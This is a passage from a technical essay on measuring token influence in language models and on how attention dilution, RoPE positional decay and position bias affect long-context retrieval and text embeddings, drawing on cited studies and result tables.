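A gradient bypasses the whole question of how to combine layers. Take the output probability $P(y \mid x)$ of the token the model predicts, differentiate it with respect to the embedding $e_j$ of each input token, and take the length of the result:

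$$g_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_j} P(y \mid x) \right\rVert_2$$

One backward pass gives $g_j$ for all positions at once, and $g_j$ already includes the effects of value vectors, residual connections and every later layer. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) proves that such a norm is proportional to the largest change in the chosen output that a tiny nudge of fixed size to that token could cause. In one of the paper's examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 for the forward pass, because it skipped the gradients for the model's parameters. An embedding model has no output probability, but its similarity score with a fixed query can replace $P$.

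"Gradient signal" can also refer to the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is used to update the model during training. That gradient measures how much a position contributes to learning, whereas $g_j$ measures how much a trained model's output responds to position $j$. A late position can have a large $g_j$ on a given input even if it contributed very little to training, as a later section discusses.

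Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, so they can mispredict the effect of swapping a word. Gradients of the output probability also shrink when the model is confident. The derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own score is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $P = 0.999$. This scales all positions in one input roughly equally, but confident inputs then contribute little to an average over many inputs. Differentiating the score before the softmax avoids this problem.

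A gradient seems good enough for checking whether a model favours certain positions on average. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared gradients with removal on ten language models with 256-token inputs. For removal, they set one embedding at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's score. They then averaged each measure over many texts to get a profile by position. The two profiles differed by 0.06 on average, and by 0.10 for the worst model, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they put all the influence at opposite ends of the input.

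The results are less clear for individual tokens. Liu and colleagues zeroed out the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using passages whose last word depends on distant clues, random removal scored −0.26 and five gradient methods scored between −1.19 and −1.32 (more negative is better). The method that integrates gradients along a path from an empty input nearly matched the others in that test, but it reached only −0.69 on a Gemma 3 model where a plain gradient norm reached −1.64. They also found high scores on early tokens, which they attributed to attention sinks, so gradients don't fully avoid that problem either.

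### Removing and replacing tokens

Removing text and running the model again measures influence directly. For a passage $T_i$ in a context $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\Delta_i = \log P(y \mid \mathcal{T}) - \log P(y \mid \mathcal{T} \setminus T_i)$$

Each removal takes one forward pass. For the 4,096-token input, that means 4,096 passes when removing single tokens, about 205 when removing 20-token sentences, and 8 when removing 512-token blocks. The tail of a language model's input often contains the question, so the test should remove only the document text there.

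Removing a passage to measure its influence fails mainly when another passage repeats the same information. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the case of two passages that both contain a release date. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get a score near zero. This will happen a lot with tails, because reports and articles often repeat their main finding in the conclusion. Testing each passage alone misses passages that only matter together. If one passage says Alice is taller than Bob and another says Bob is taller than Charlie, neither is enough by itself to tell whether Alice or Charlie is taller.

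The Shapley value deals with both. It adds the *n* passages to an empty context one at a time, notes how much the output's probability rises when passage *i* arrives, and averages that rise over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \left( p_{\pi}^{\text{after } i} - p_{\pi}^{\text{before } i} \right)$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and the two probabilities are those just after and just before passage *i* is added. Computing this exactly is infeasible for 200 passages, so the usual estimate averages over a random sample of orders, which takes about one forward pass per passage per order. Wang and colleagues use fewer passes by scoring groups of passages, keeping the best groups and splitting them. They also average only each passage's largest effects (for example, the top 20%), since a passage may matter only when another particular passage is present.

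There are also several ways to remove a token. Deleting it shifts the positions of everything after it. Setting its embedding to zero keeps the positions but gives the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Masking it in every layer also keeps the positions. Jin and colleagues replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as a letter with another letter, and did this twice. The two results for the same token had a rank correlation of only 0.59 to 0.71, so a single swap is a noisy measurement and it is better to average several.

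Removing 512 tokens does more damage than removing 20, wherever they are, so a fair test compares the tail with another block of the same length. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods on the same principle, by making each retain the same expected amount of the input.

Removal experiments can also be used to train a faster method that predicts their results. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) masked random parts of 2,000 inputs, 32 times each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. They then learned one coefficient per attention head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of masking. Once trained, their method, AT2, scores a new input in less than half the time of one forward pass. It performed about as well as running many removals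 on each input, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did quite badly. This suggests that attention weights contain information about influence, though mostly in certain heads.

### What happens on long prompts

Most of these tests use a few hundred tokens, but *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* uses up to 10,000. Its prompts contain irrelevant text, one sentence with a password, and a question about the password. The "hit ratio" is the share of a method's total score that falls on the system prompt, the password sentence and the question. The table gives results for Mistral 7B. The ratio to an even share is the hit ratio divided by the value in the first row, calculated the same way as for tail mass.

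| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Ratio to even share | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Ratio to even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.20% | 1.0 | 0.72% | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.22% | 1.4 | 1.17% | 1.6 |
| Shapley estimate (TokenSHAP) | 15.54% | 2.2 | 3.73% | 5.2 |
| Learned head weights (AT2) | 20.43% | 2.8 | 5.59% | 7.8 |
| Attention bias optimisation (ABO) | 45.34% | 6.3 | 15.43% | 21.4 |

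Zhang and colleagues' method, ABO, searches for the smallest set of additions to the attention scores that makes the model produce the answer. At 10,000 tokens, every older method put over 90% of its score on irrelevant text, and they conclude that attribution collapses as inputs get longer.

I think that is half right. The hit ratio is diluted in the same way as tail mass, because a 10,000-token prompt has far more irrelevant text to collect small scores. Relative to an even share, every method in the table did better on the longer prompt. But the gradient norm was weak at both lengths, and there were some real failures. For example, gradient times input on Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens scored 1.68%, when an even split would have scored 1.88%.

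A second experiment tested how well the scores rank tokens, rather than how well they estimate shares. It deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and measured how accurately Qwen3-14B answered questions about them. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was 79.6% using gradient norms, 81.2% using AT2 and 45.5% using uninformative scores. With 95% deleted, accuracy was 10.1% using gradient norms, 36.2% using AT2, 51.2% using ABO and 0% using uninformative scores. Gradient norms can separate the useless half of a document from the rest but can't pick out the few sentences that matter, so a low gradient on one 20-token sentence in the tail is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

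### A positional bias that survives scrambling

If influence follows position whatever the text says, shuffling the words shouldn't change it. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, tested this layer by layer on GPT-2, GPT-Neo 2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B. Their measure, layer conductance, asks how much of the prediction passes through position *s* at layer $\ell$:

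$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the score of the next token, $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is one component of the vector at that position, and $\alpha$ moves the input from all zeros to its real value. They slid a 10-word window over eight texts one word at a time, so each word passed through all ten positions and no position could look important just because of the words that tend to appear there.

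Importance varied with position in almost the same way for every text, including a story with its words shuffled (correlations above 0.99). The last two of the ten positions, which would have 20% of the importance under an even split, had 30% to 40% in early layers and nearly all of it at the final layer. Early positions had a smaller peak that shrank in deeper layers. The pattern was similar with 50-word windows, but the middle positions had even less importance.

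Some of this is built in, because the prediction comes from the last position's final vector and importance has to end up there. A rising recency figure at layer 20 may only mean that earlier layers have already moved the early words' information to the end, so it is weak evidence of whether the model used those words. A correlation above 0.99 is also easier to get when ten points share one tall peak. The early layers are more informative, and they do show a bias towards recent words that doesn't depend on meaning.

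Jin and colleagues got a different result on their lookup prompts, where the effect of replacing a token was nearly independent of its position. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, since predicting the next word of a story depends mostly on the last few words, while looking up a key depends on one record, wherever it is. A profile measured on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will find a fact in the tail.

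### When attention and influence disagree

Removal is the better test of influence, run on inputs where only the tail contains the answer. Measures that take less compute can then help explain the result. If the deciding sentence has a low weight but replacing it changes the answer, the model is using the tail, through a few heads or through intermediate tokens, and there is no neglect to fix. If the sentence has a high weight but replacing it does nothing, the first thing to check is its value norms. The next is whether another passage gives the same fact, which can be tested by removing both. A low weight, no effect from removal, and a wrong answer together indicate neglect. When a gradient and removal give conflicting results for a sentence, removal is more reliable, provided its effect is averaged over several replacements and compared with the effect of removing a block of equal length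 elsewhere.

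## How much of the loss comes from length alone

If an input grows from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens and the model scores the deciding sentence exactly as before, the sentence still loses attention because the added tokens take a share of it. This dilution happens even if the model has no bias against any part of the input, so it has to be subtracted from a measured fall in attention before the remainder can be evidence about the effect of position.

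### What the softmax predicts

Take one head, and suppose that each of the sentence's $m$ tokens scores $\Delta$ points above every other token, with all the others tied. The weight on the whole sentence is then

$$A = \frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{m\,e^{\Delta} + (N-m)}$$

In the running example, $m$ is 20. With an advantage of 5, each token in the sentence counts as much as $e^5$, or about 148, ordinary tokens. The sentence adds 2,968 to the sum and the other 4,076 tokens add 1 each, so the sentence gets 2,968/7,044, or 42%, of the attention. The table repeats the calculation for longer inputs and for a weaker and a stronger head.

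| Tokens in the input | Advantage of 3 | Advantage of 5 | Advantage of 8 | Advantage needed for 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.0% | 42% | 94% | 5.00 |
| 8,192 | 4.7% | 27% | 88% | 5.70 |
| 32,768 | 1.2% | 8% | 65% | 7.08 |
| 131,072 | 0.3% | 2% | 31% | 8.47 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for the advantage:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{N-m}{m} + \ln\frac{A}{1-A}$$

If $A$ is to stay constant, only the first term changes, and it grows like $\ln N$. Each doubling of the input requires about 0.69 more points of advantage, and going from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens requires 2.08 more. A head with fixed scores doesn't make even this modest increase, so $A$ falls.

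Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove a more general version, which they call softmax crowding. They let the scores of the irrelevant tokens be independent random draws from one distribution. By the law of large numbers, the sum of the exponentials then grows in proportion to $N$. The relevant token's own term stays fixed, so its weight goes to zero. To hold the weight at $p$, the token's score must be about

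$$s = \ln N + \ln M + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $M$ is the average of $e^{X}$ over the irrelevant scores $X$.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) extends the result from one head to whole networks. For a fixed vocabulary, every softmax head must eventually spread its attention out as tokens are added, even if it was sharp at its training lengths. The theorem describes the limit, though, and a head with an advantage of 8 still gives the sentence 65% of its attention at 32,768 tokens, so it may never have this problem in practice.

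### When the other tokens don't tie

Real scores vary, and because of the exponential, this variation increases $M$. If the irrelevant scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, $M$ is $e^{0.5}$ times larger than if they all equaled the average, which has the same effect as reducing the advantage by half a point. The sentence's share of attention falls from 42% to 31%, or to 9% with a standard deviation of 2. An advantage measured against the average token therefore overstates how much attention the sentence will get.

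An attention sink makes the proportional decline smaller. Suppose the first token takes half of the total attention weight at 4,096 tokens and keeps the same score as the input grows. The sentence's share then falls from 21% at 4,096 tokens to 7% at 32,768, a threefold drop, compared with fivefold in the calculation without a sink. The sink greatly reduces the sentence's share at short lengths, so the later dilution looks smaller.

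The assumption does not hold for ALiBi, because its distance penalty leaves far-off tokens adding almost nothing to the softmax sum. In the head with the smallest slope, 1/256, all earlier tokens together add about as much as 256 unpenalised ones, however long the input is, so dilution nearly stops. A distant sentence still loses weight through its own penalty, which is positional decay in the strict sense.

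The largest departures come from a few tokens that score nearly as high as the right ones. In the running example, a second 20-token sentence with the same advantage takes the first from 42% to 30%, and five such rivals take it to 14%. Doing as much damage with neutral text would take about 14,700 extra tokens. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, put this as a bound. If at least $k$ distractors score within $\delta$ points of the target token, its weight can't exceed

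$$\frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-\delta}}$$

If 100 other tokens have attention scores within one point of the target's before softmax, the target gets at most 2.6% of the attention weight, whatever the length of the input. In one study, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped sharply when more code was added around the same one-line bug, or more transactions around the same faulty bank transaction. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the added lines were the same kind of material as the target, so the number of tokens with similar scores probably grew too.

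*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* separates the effect of length from the effect of competing sentences. Each prompt contains a sentence that gives the secret code of some named thing, such as a river, and the rest is either neutral text or sentences of the same form. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy stayed at 0.96 or above with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Filling the same space with sentences of the same form cut accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21.

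Nearly all of that damage came from sentences that gave the same key a different code. In 2,048-token prompts, one such sentence raised the loss from 0.03 to 1.37 nats, and two raised it to 2.24. If the model had split its probability evenly between the true code and one rival, the loss would have been ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the loss grew faster than an even split predicts.

The same experiments show that dilution can be harmless. In short prompts, the eight heads that attended most to the evidence placed an average weight of 0.51 to 0.77 on it, depending on the model. In the Qwen2.5 model above, the loss stayed near zero until that weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This threshold is a rough guide for small models, because the experiments used one synthetic lookup task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and did not manipulate attention directly.

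### The 2023 entropy argument

*LM-Infinite* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes an older argument for dilution, based on entropy. It gives three reasons why language models of that time failed on inputs longer than their training segments, which were often 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. One is the proposition that if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, attention entropy grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

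The proof is short. Write $w_i$ for the scores, all between $-B$ and $B$, and $p_i$ for the weights. The entropy is

$$H = \ln\sum_j e^{w_j} - \sum_i p_i w_i$$

The first term is at least $\ln(n e^{-B}) = \ln n - B$, and the second subtracts at most $B$, so $H \ge \ln n - 2B$. Entropy is therefore always within $2B$ nats of its maximum. With $B = 3$, it is at least 2.3 nats at 4,096 tokens and 4.4 at 32,768. The proposition does not cover ALiBi, because ALiBi's penalties have no lower bound.

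Han and colleagues then measured Llama 2, which had trained on 4,000-token segments, and found that its attention entropy kept rising roughly as the logarithm of context length. They took this as one cause of failure on long inputs, but it can't have been the main one. Llama 2's perplexity on scientific papers went from 3.8 at 4,000 tokens to about 8,500 at 8,000, while doubling the length in the running example only lowers the sentence's attention weight from 42% to 27%. Such a sudden collapse suggests a problem with how the model handles positions, and Han and colleagues found that attention scores jumped once the distance between tokens exceeded anything seen in training.

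Their ablation on the first LLaMA model fits this reading. The unmodified model's loss rose sharply as soon as inputs passed the training length. When they capped the distances but still let the model attend to every token, the loss kept rising, which they attributed to the growing number of tokens. The cap also makes all tokens beyond the training length look equally far away, so some of the increase may come from lost information about order.

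### Measurements from 2026

Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, fitted a decay law directly. They trained a one-layer, one-head model with RoPE to copy the token $K$ places before the end of a random sequence, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and tested it on up to 48. The target is always the same distance from the reading position, so distance can't explain any fall in its weight. The head's attention peaked at the correct place at every length, in every training run, while the height of the peak declined. They fitted the target's weight with

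$$a(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha + c\,(L-1)}$$

where $L$ is the sequence length. The fits had an R-squared of 0.914, 0.926 and 0.943 for $K$ = 1, 2 and 3.

This is the softmax formula for a single target token. If all the other tokens had the same score, $\alpha$ would be 1 and $c$ would be $e^{-\Delta}$. For $K = 2$, the fit gives $\alpha = 1.06$ and $c = 0.0067$, which corresponds to an advantage of $\Delta = 5.0$ and happens to match the running example. For $K = 1$, $c$ is 0.022 and the advantage is 3.8.

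The rate depends a lot on the model. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 cut $c$ from 0.0070 to 0.0004, and splitting the same width over four heads lowered the peak weight at 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30. The one-head model with $K = 2$ still copied correctly every time at 0.69, another case of dilution without errors. The same head with learned absolute positions failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training lengths, because training had never updated the later position vectors.

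The derivation supports the law better than the measurements do. Over a range of 12 to 48 tokens, many slowly falling curves would fit nearly as well, and R-squared fell to 0.72 when the training lengths ran from 8 to 32. Extending the fit to 4,096 tokens would predict a weight of 3.5%, but that length is 85 times the longest one tested.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* covers more realistic lengths, with language models of 345 million parameters trained on 8,000-token contexts. Each input of length $L$ is the last $L$ tokens of one of 100 passages, so a longer input only adds earlier text, as in the tail-mass test described earlier. The final 16 tokens are the attending tokens. The absolute change in entropy from the 8,000-token version is computed for each attending token and head, then averaged.

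The plain model lets every token attend to all earlier ones and uses HoPE, a variant of RoPE that keeps the fast rotations and drops the slow ones. Its average entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. The number of effective tokens therefore grew about fourteenfold, from roughly 85 to 1,180, while the input grew eightfold.

If attention had stayed equally even, its entropy would have risen by only ln 8, or 2.08 nats, but the measured rise was 2.63. Dilution alone could account for the excess. In the running example, dilution raises entropy by 3.3 nats between 4,096 and 32,768 tokens, because weight also shifts from 20 tokens to thousands of others.

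The comparison then tested whether sharpening the attention would bring accuracy back. At inference time, with no retraining, it multiplied the query at position $p$ (counting from zero) by

$$1 + 0.1\,\ln\left(\max\left(\frac{p+1}{8192},\,1\right)\right)$$

The factor is 1 up to 8,192 tokens and about 1.21 at 64,000. The table shows the plain model's accuracy on tasks that require one or two planted facts, measured as the percentage of examples in which it predicted every answer token correctly.

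| Tokens | Entropy drift, unscaled | Entropy drift, scaled | One fact, unscaled | One fact, scaled | Two facts, unscaled | Two facts, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 99 | 100 | 92 | 98 |
| 32,000 | 1.66 | 0.85 | 75 | 100 | 4 | 97 |
| 64,000 | 2.64 | 1.31 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| 128,000 | not measured | not measured | 0 | 98 | 0 | 48 |

This is the best evidence that dilution by itself can destroy retrieval, since the weights and position encoding didn't change and a mild sharpening recovered most of the loss. The size of the factor also makes sense, because multiplying all scores by 1.21 raises an advantage of 10 by about 2.08, which is the increase needed to offset an eightfold longer input. An advantage of 5 gains only half that, which may be why the entropy drift only halved.

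The recovery was much weaker on a task that requires following a chain of three variable assignments. The unscaled model scored 54% at 8,000 tokens and 5% at 32,000, and scaling raised the 32,000-token score to only 18%. At 345 million parameters, the model is also much smaller than the ones most people use.

NSA, the sparse design described earlier that ranked the wrong blocks first, had an entropy drift of only 0.31 nats at 64,000 tokens, but it found a single fact only 25% of the time at 32,000. HiLS, which also lets each token attend to a fixed number of text blocks, had a drift of 0.20 nats and still found the fact 99% of the time at 512,000. Limiting the number of blocks each token attends to removes dilution inside the softmax, but the selection step before it can still pick the wrong text.

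Plain RoPE gave a very different curve, with the full-attention model finding the single fact 100% of the time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. Stretching the rotations to fit the longer input, with a slight sharpening, restored retrieval to 99%. As with Llama 2, the drop came from positions outside the training range.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to pick the relevant document from a whole corpus placed in its input. A document's place in the input can't matter, because documents can't attend to one another and each restarts its own position numbering. The model had trained on 256 documents at a time. On a set of web search queries, it chose the right document 95.8% of the time among 500 documents and 0.2% of the time among 10,000, which is about a million tokens. In one layer,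 the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the size of that output barely changed.

Dilution by equally irrelevant documents accounts for only part of the fall. Twenty times as many of them would cut the odds for a share of 0.91 by a factor of 20, which leaves a share of about 0.34. The corpus also contains documents chosen because they resemble the right answer to some query, and a bigger corpus includes more of them. Dilution in early layers may also blur the query that later layers use, which would lower the advantage itself.

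Together, scaling the scores with $\log N$ and restricting attention to selected documents raised the figure at 10,000 documents to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional retriever built on the same base model. The section on remedies covers other changes to the softmax.

### Separating dilution from positional decay

Dilution lowers the weight at every position by the same factor. Within one head and one input, the ratio of two tokens' weights is $e^{s_i - s_j}$, because the softmax sum cancels, so extra tokens can't change the ratio unless they change the scores. Moving the deciding sentence within an input of fixed length should therefore not change its weight. If the weight drops as the sentence moves toward the end, position is affecting it.

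Both effects are easiest to see after converting the measured weight back into an advantage:

$$\hat\Delta = \ln\frac{A}{1-A-a_{r1}} + \ln\frac{N-m-1}{m}$$

Here $a_{r1}$ is the weight on the first token, which this formula leaves out in case it is a sink. Under pure dilution, $\hat\Delta$ stays the same at every length. This restates the $1/N$ form as one number per measurement, which is easier to compare than a curve. With no sink, a sentence that gets 42% of the weight at 4,096 tokens and 8% at 32,768 has an advantage of $\hat\Delta = 5.0$ at both lengths. If it got 2% at 32,768 instead, the advantage would be 3.5, and dilution would not explain the drop of 1.5.

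Suppose an encoder gives the sentence 42% of its attention near the front of a 4,096-token input and 21% in the tail. At 32,768 tokens, the figures are 8.3% and 3.2%. The sentence's score advantage over the other tokens is 5 near the front and 4 in the tail at both lengths. Between the front of the short input and the tail of the long one, the log-odds of its attention share fall by 3.08, of which 2.08 comes from length and 1 from position. Measured this way, length alone accounts for about two thirds of the loss.

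The added text should lengthen the input without changing the sentence's distance from the position the model reads from. For a language model, which reads from the last token, it should go at the beginning. For an encoder that reads from [CLS], it should go after the sentence, because text in front would change length and distance at once. The encoder also needs a separate test that moves the sentence at fixed length. In both cases the added text should be neutral, because a rival statement lowers $\hat\Delta$ and the drop looks like positional decay.

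Each head needs its own $\hat\Delta$, because a mixture of strong and weak heads doesn't follow any single head's formula. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* chooses eight heads in the short prompt and follows them at every length, which is a sensible default. Moving a sentence also changes the text before it, which in a language model slightly changes the sentence's own vectors, so a difference of a few tenths of a point on one document means little.

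Hiding the extra text with the attention mask while keeping its position numbers does not isolate the effect of length. The same paper tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with the neutral text visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Masking removes all the dilution, but it leaves a gap in positions thousands of tokens wide, which probably did not occur in training.

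## Encoders that read from the first token

In an encoder that reads from [CLS], the first token, any preference for nearby tokens reduces the weight of tokens near the end, on top of dilution. Most of the evidence comes from embedding models for search, where neglecting those tokens means that a document with the answer near its end doesn't appear in the results.

### The RoPE score from position 0

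RoPE's rotation angles are proportional to position, so at position 0 the query of [CLS] does not turn at all. The key of token *n* turns by $n\theta_j$ in coordinate pair *j*, and the score (before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) is

$$q_{\text{CLS}}^\top R(n)\,k_n \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{d/2} |q_j|\,|k_j|\,\cos(n\theta_j + \phi_j), \qquad \theta_j = b^{-2(j-1)/d}$$

Here $R(n)$ is the rotation, $q_j$ and $k_j$ are the two-coordinate pieces of the query and key, $\phi_j$ is the angle between those pieces before rotation, and *b* is a constant called the base, typically 10,000. *LMK > CLS Landmark Pooling for Dense Embeddings* (Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the form of the score on the left. *Mitigating Posterior Salience Attenuation in Long-Context LLMs with Positional Contrastive Decoding* (2025) gives the sum of cosines on the right for any two tokens.

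The simplest case is a key identical to the query, with its length spread evenly over the pairs. All the $\phi_j$ are then zero, every pair has the same weight, and the score at distance *n* is the score at distance 0 multiplied by a position factor:

$$F(n) = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d/2}\cos(n\theta_j) \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(b/n) - 0.577}{\ln b}$$

The approximation requires many pairs and a distance well above 1 but well below the base. The values below come from the exact integral, which also covers long distances.

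| Distance from [CLS] | Base 10,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 3,840 (middle of the tail) | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 8,192 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Suppose a perfect match scores 10 at distance 0 and all other tokens score 0. With base 10,000, the 20-token deciding sentence gets 28% of the attention if it is about 100 tokens from [CLS], but 0.8% if it is in the middle of the tail, only slightly more than the 0.5% it would get if attention were spread evenly. With base 1,000,000 it gets 72% and 15%, so a higher base slows the decay a lot but doesn't remove it.

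The factor falls slowly because RoPE spaces its rotation speeds geometrically. With base 10,000, half of the pairs have turned by less than one radian at distance 100, and a quarter of all pairs are still below one radian at distance 1,000. These slow pairs keep the score up while the fast ones cancel each other out.

That is hard to reconcile with the survey by Mohsin and colleagues, which describes attention scores between distant tokens under RoPE as "exponentially dampened". Their own lemma doesn't support this, because it bounds the average of the cosines by $2/(\Omega\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the distance and $\Omega$ the width of the frequency band, and that bound shrinks only as one over distance. The lemma also assumes evenly spaced frequencies, which RoPE doesn't use. For a band of width 1, the bound at distance 1,000 is 0.002, about a hundredth of the 0.19 in the table. The appendix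 of *Mitigating Posterior Salience Attenuation* also derives decay as a power of the distance. Even after the softmax, which does exponentiate the scores, the weight on a matching token falls only as a power of distance, roughly $n^{-1.1}$ in the 10-point example.

### Where the arithmetic stops

For a general query and key, *CoPE* (2026) states that an upper bound on the score from [CLS] decreases with distance. Doshi and colleagues conclude from the formula that the score itself shrinks as *n* grows, which is too strong.

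Real queries differ from the keys they match, so the $\phi_j$ aren't zero, and training can set them. The slowest pair turns by about 0.0001 radians per token. If the key's piece lags the query's by 0.4 radians in that pair, the pair contributes most at a distance of 4,000 tokens rather than at 0. A head can therefore learn to prefer distant tokens, at least in its slow pairs.

The factor also oscillates. A head with 64 coordinates has only 32 rotation speeds, and with base 10,000 its exact factor is 0.56 at distance 100 and 0.48 at distance 103, where a smooth curve would give about 0.44 at both. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026) describes earlier work on these "attention waves", in which information in a trough gets too little attention.

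RoPE biases a [CLS] encoder towards the start of the input, and training can strengthen or undo this bias. How much of it remains in a trained model has to be measured.

### Attention from [CLS] in trained encoders

Doshi and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT-base, the multilingual counterpart of ModernBERT, for retrieval with [CLS] pooling at several maximum lengths. In documents of more than 8,192 tokens, final-layer attention from [CLS] was concentrated on the early tokens. Fine-tuning on longer sequences spread attention more evenly, though still not uniformly, and the concentration got much worse beyond the length used in fine-tuning.

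The plots cover one layer, and in ModernBERT-type models [CLS] attends to the whole input in only some layers. The effect of training length is still informative because all these models use the same rotation formula, so differences between their curves must come from training.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, examined attention in the last six layers of another [CLS]-type encoder, mGTE, in blocks of 128 tokens. The first block got the most attention. Attention then rose slightly in the middle and late parts of the document, which a steady decay with distance would not produce.

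### Moving text around in the input

As the section on influence explained, attention weights don't show whether the output suffers. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested the embeddings directly by inserting placeholder text (an extended "Lorem ipsum") at the beginning, middle or end of a document. The inserted text was 5% to 100% of the document's length. They compared the new embedding with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An insertion at the beginning lowered the similarity by up to 8.5% more than one in the middle and up to 12.3% more than one at the end.

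For insertions of about a fifth of the text, they split the results by position encoding:

| Position encoding | Similarity after insertion at the beginning | Similarity after insertion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| RoPE | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

(The RoPE gap is larger than the headline 12.3%, which is presumably an average over all the models.)

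This test probably exaggerates the bias. Inserting text at the beginning moves every original token to a new position, while inserting it at the end moves none. Lee and colleagues also shortened texts that exceeded a model's window by removing tokens from the end. If a document already fills the window, text inserted at the end is removed before encoding, and the similarity is exactly 1. Text inserted at the beginning is kept and pushes some of the original ending out of the window.

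The removal test avoids part of this problem, since removing text never makes a document too long. Removing half the sentences from the beginning gave a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing half from the end. Removing them from the middle lowered similarity no more than removing them from the end, so only the start of the document stood out.

A simpler comparison embeds the whole text and then each third of it separately. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) did this for six embedding models on two sets of 10,000 passages. On short encyclopedia passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, with an average of 146 words, the whole text was closest to its beginning, then its middle, then its end, for all six models. The passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, averaged 339 words and gave a less tidy picture:

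| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 0.920 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| stella_en_400M_v5 | 0.926 | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.898 | 0.744 | 0.781 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.868 | 0.778 | 0.782 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.843 | 0.740 | 0.765 |

The beginning scores highest in every row, but in three of the six models the end scores higher than the middle. The end came last for these same models on SQuAD, so part of the pattern must come from the passages. A web article often opens with a summary and closes with a conclusion, and both resemble the whole text more than a paragraph from the middle does, regardless of how the model treats position.

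*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* also measured retrieval, using questions whose answers lie in a known third of a FineWeb-Edu passage of 500 to 1,024 words. For bge-m3, which takes its embedding from [CLS], NDCG@10 (a rating of the first ten results, out of 100) fell from 88.6 for answers in the first third to 80.4 for answers in the last. The keyword method BM25, which ignores word order, stayed between 88.8 and 89.6, so questions about the ends of passages were not inherently harder. Rerankers, which process the question and the passage together, also changed little, with one falling from 95.2 to 94.7. Rerankers are transformers too, so a transformer can use the end of a passage when the question is in the input, but an embedding model has to compress the passage without the question.

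### Taking the content out

Schuhmacher and colleagues joined three to six Wikipedia articles on different subjects, each 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long, into one document of at most 8,192 tokens. They used every possible order, so each article appeared in each position equally often, which removed almost all the influence of content. A model without a position bias should produce a document vector that is, on average, equally similar to the articles in all positions.

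The models tested were mGTE, which takes its embedding from the first token, and jina-v3, which averages over all tokens. Each document consisted of three articles, and the table gives the average similarity between the document and the article in each position.

| Model and language | First article | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
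| jina-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

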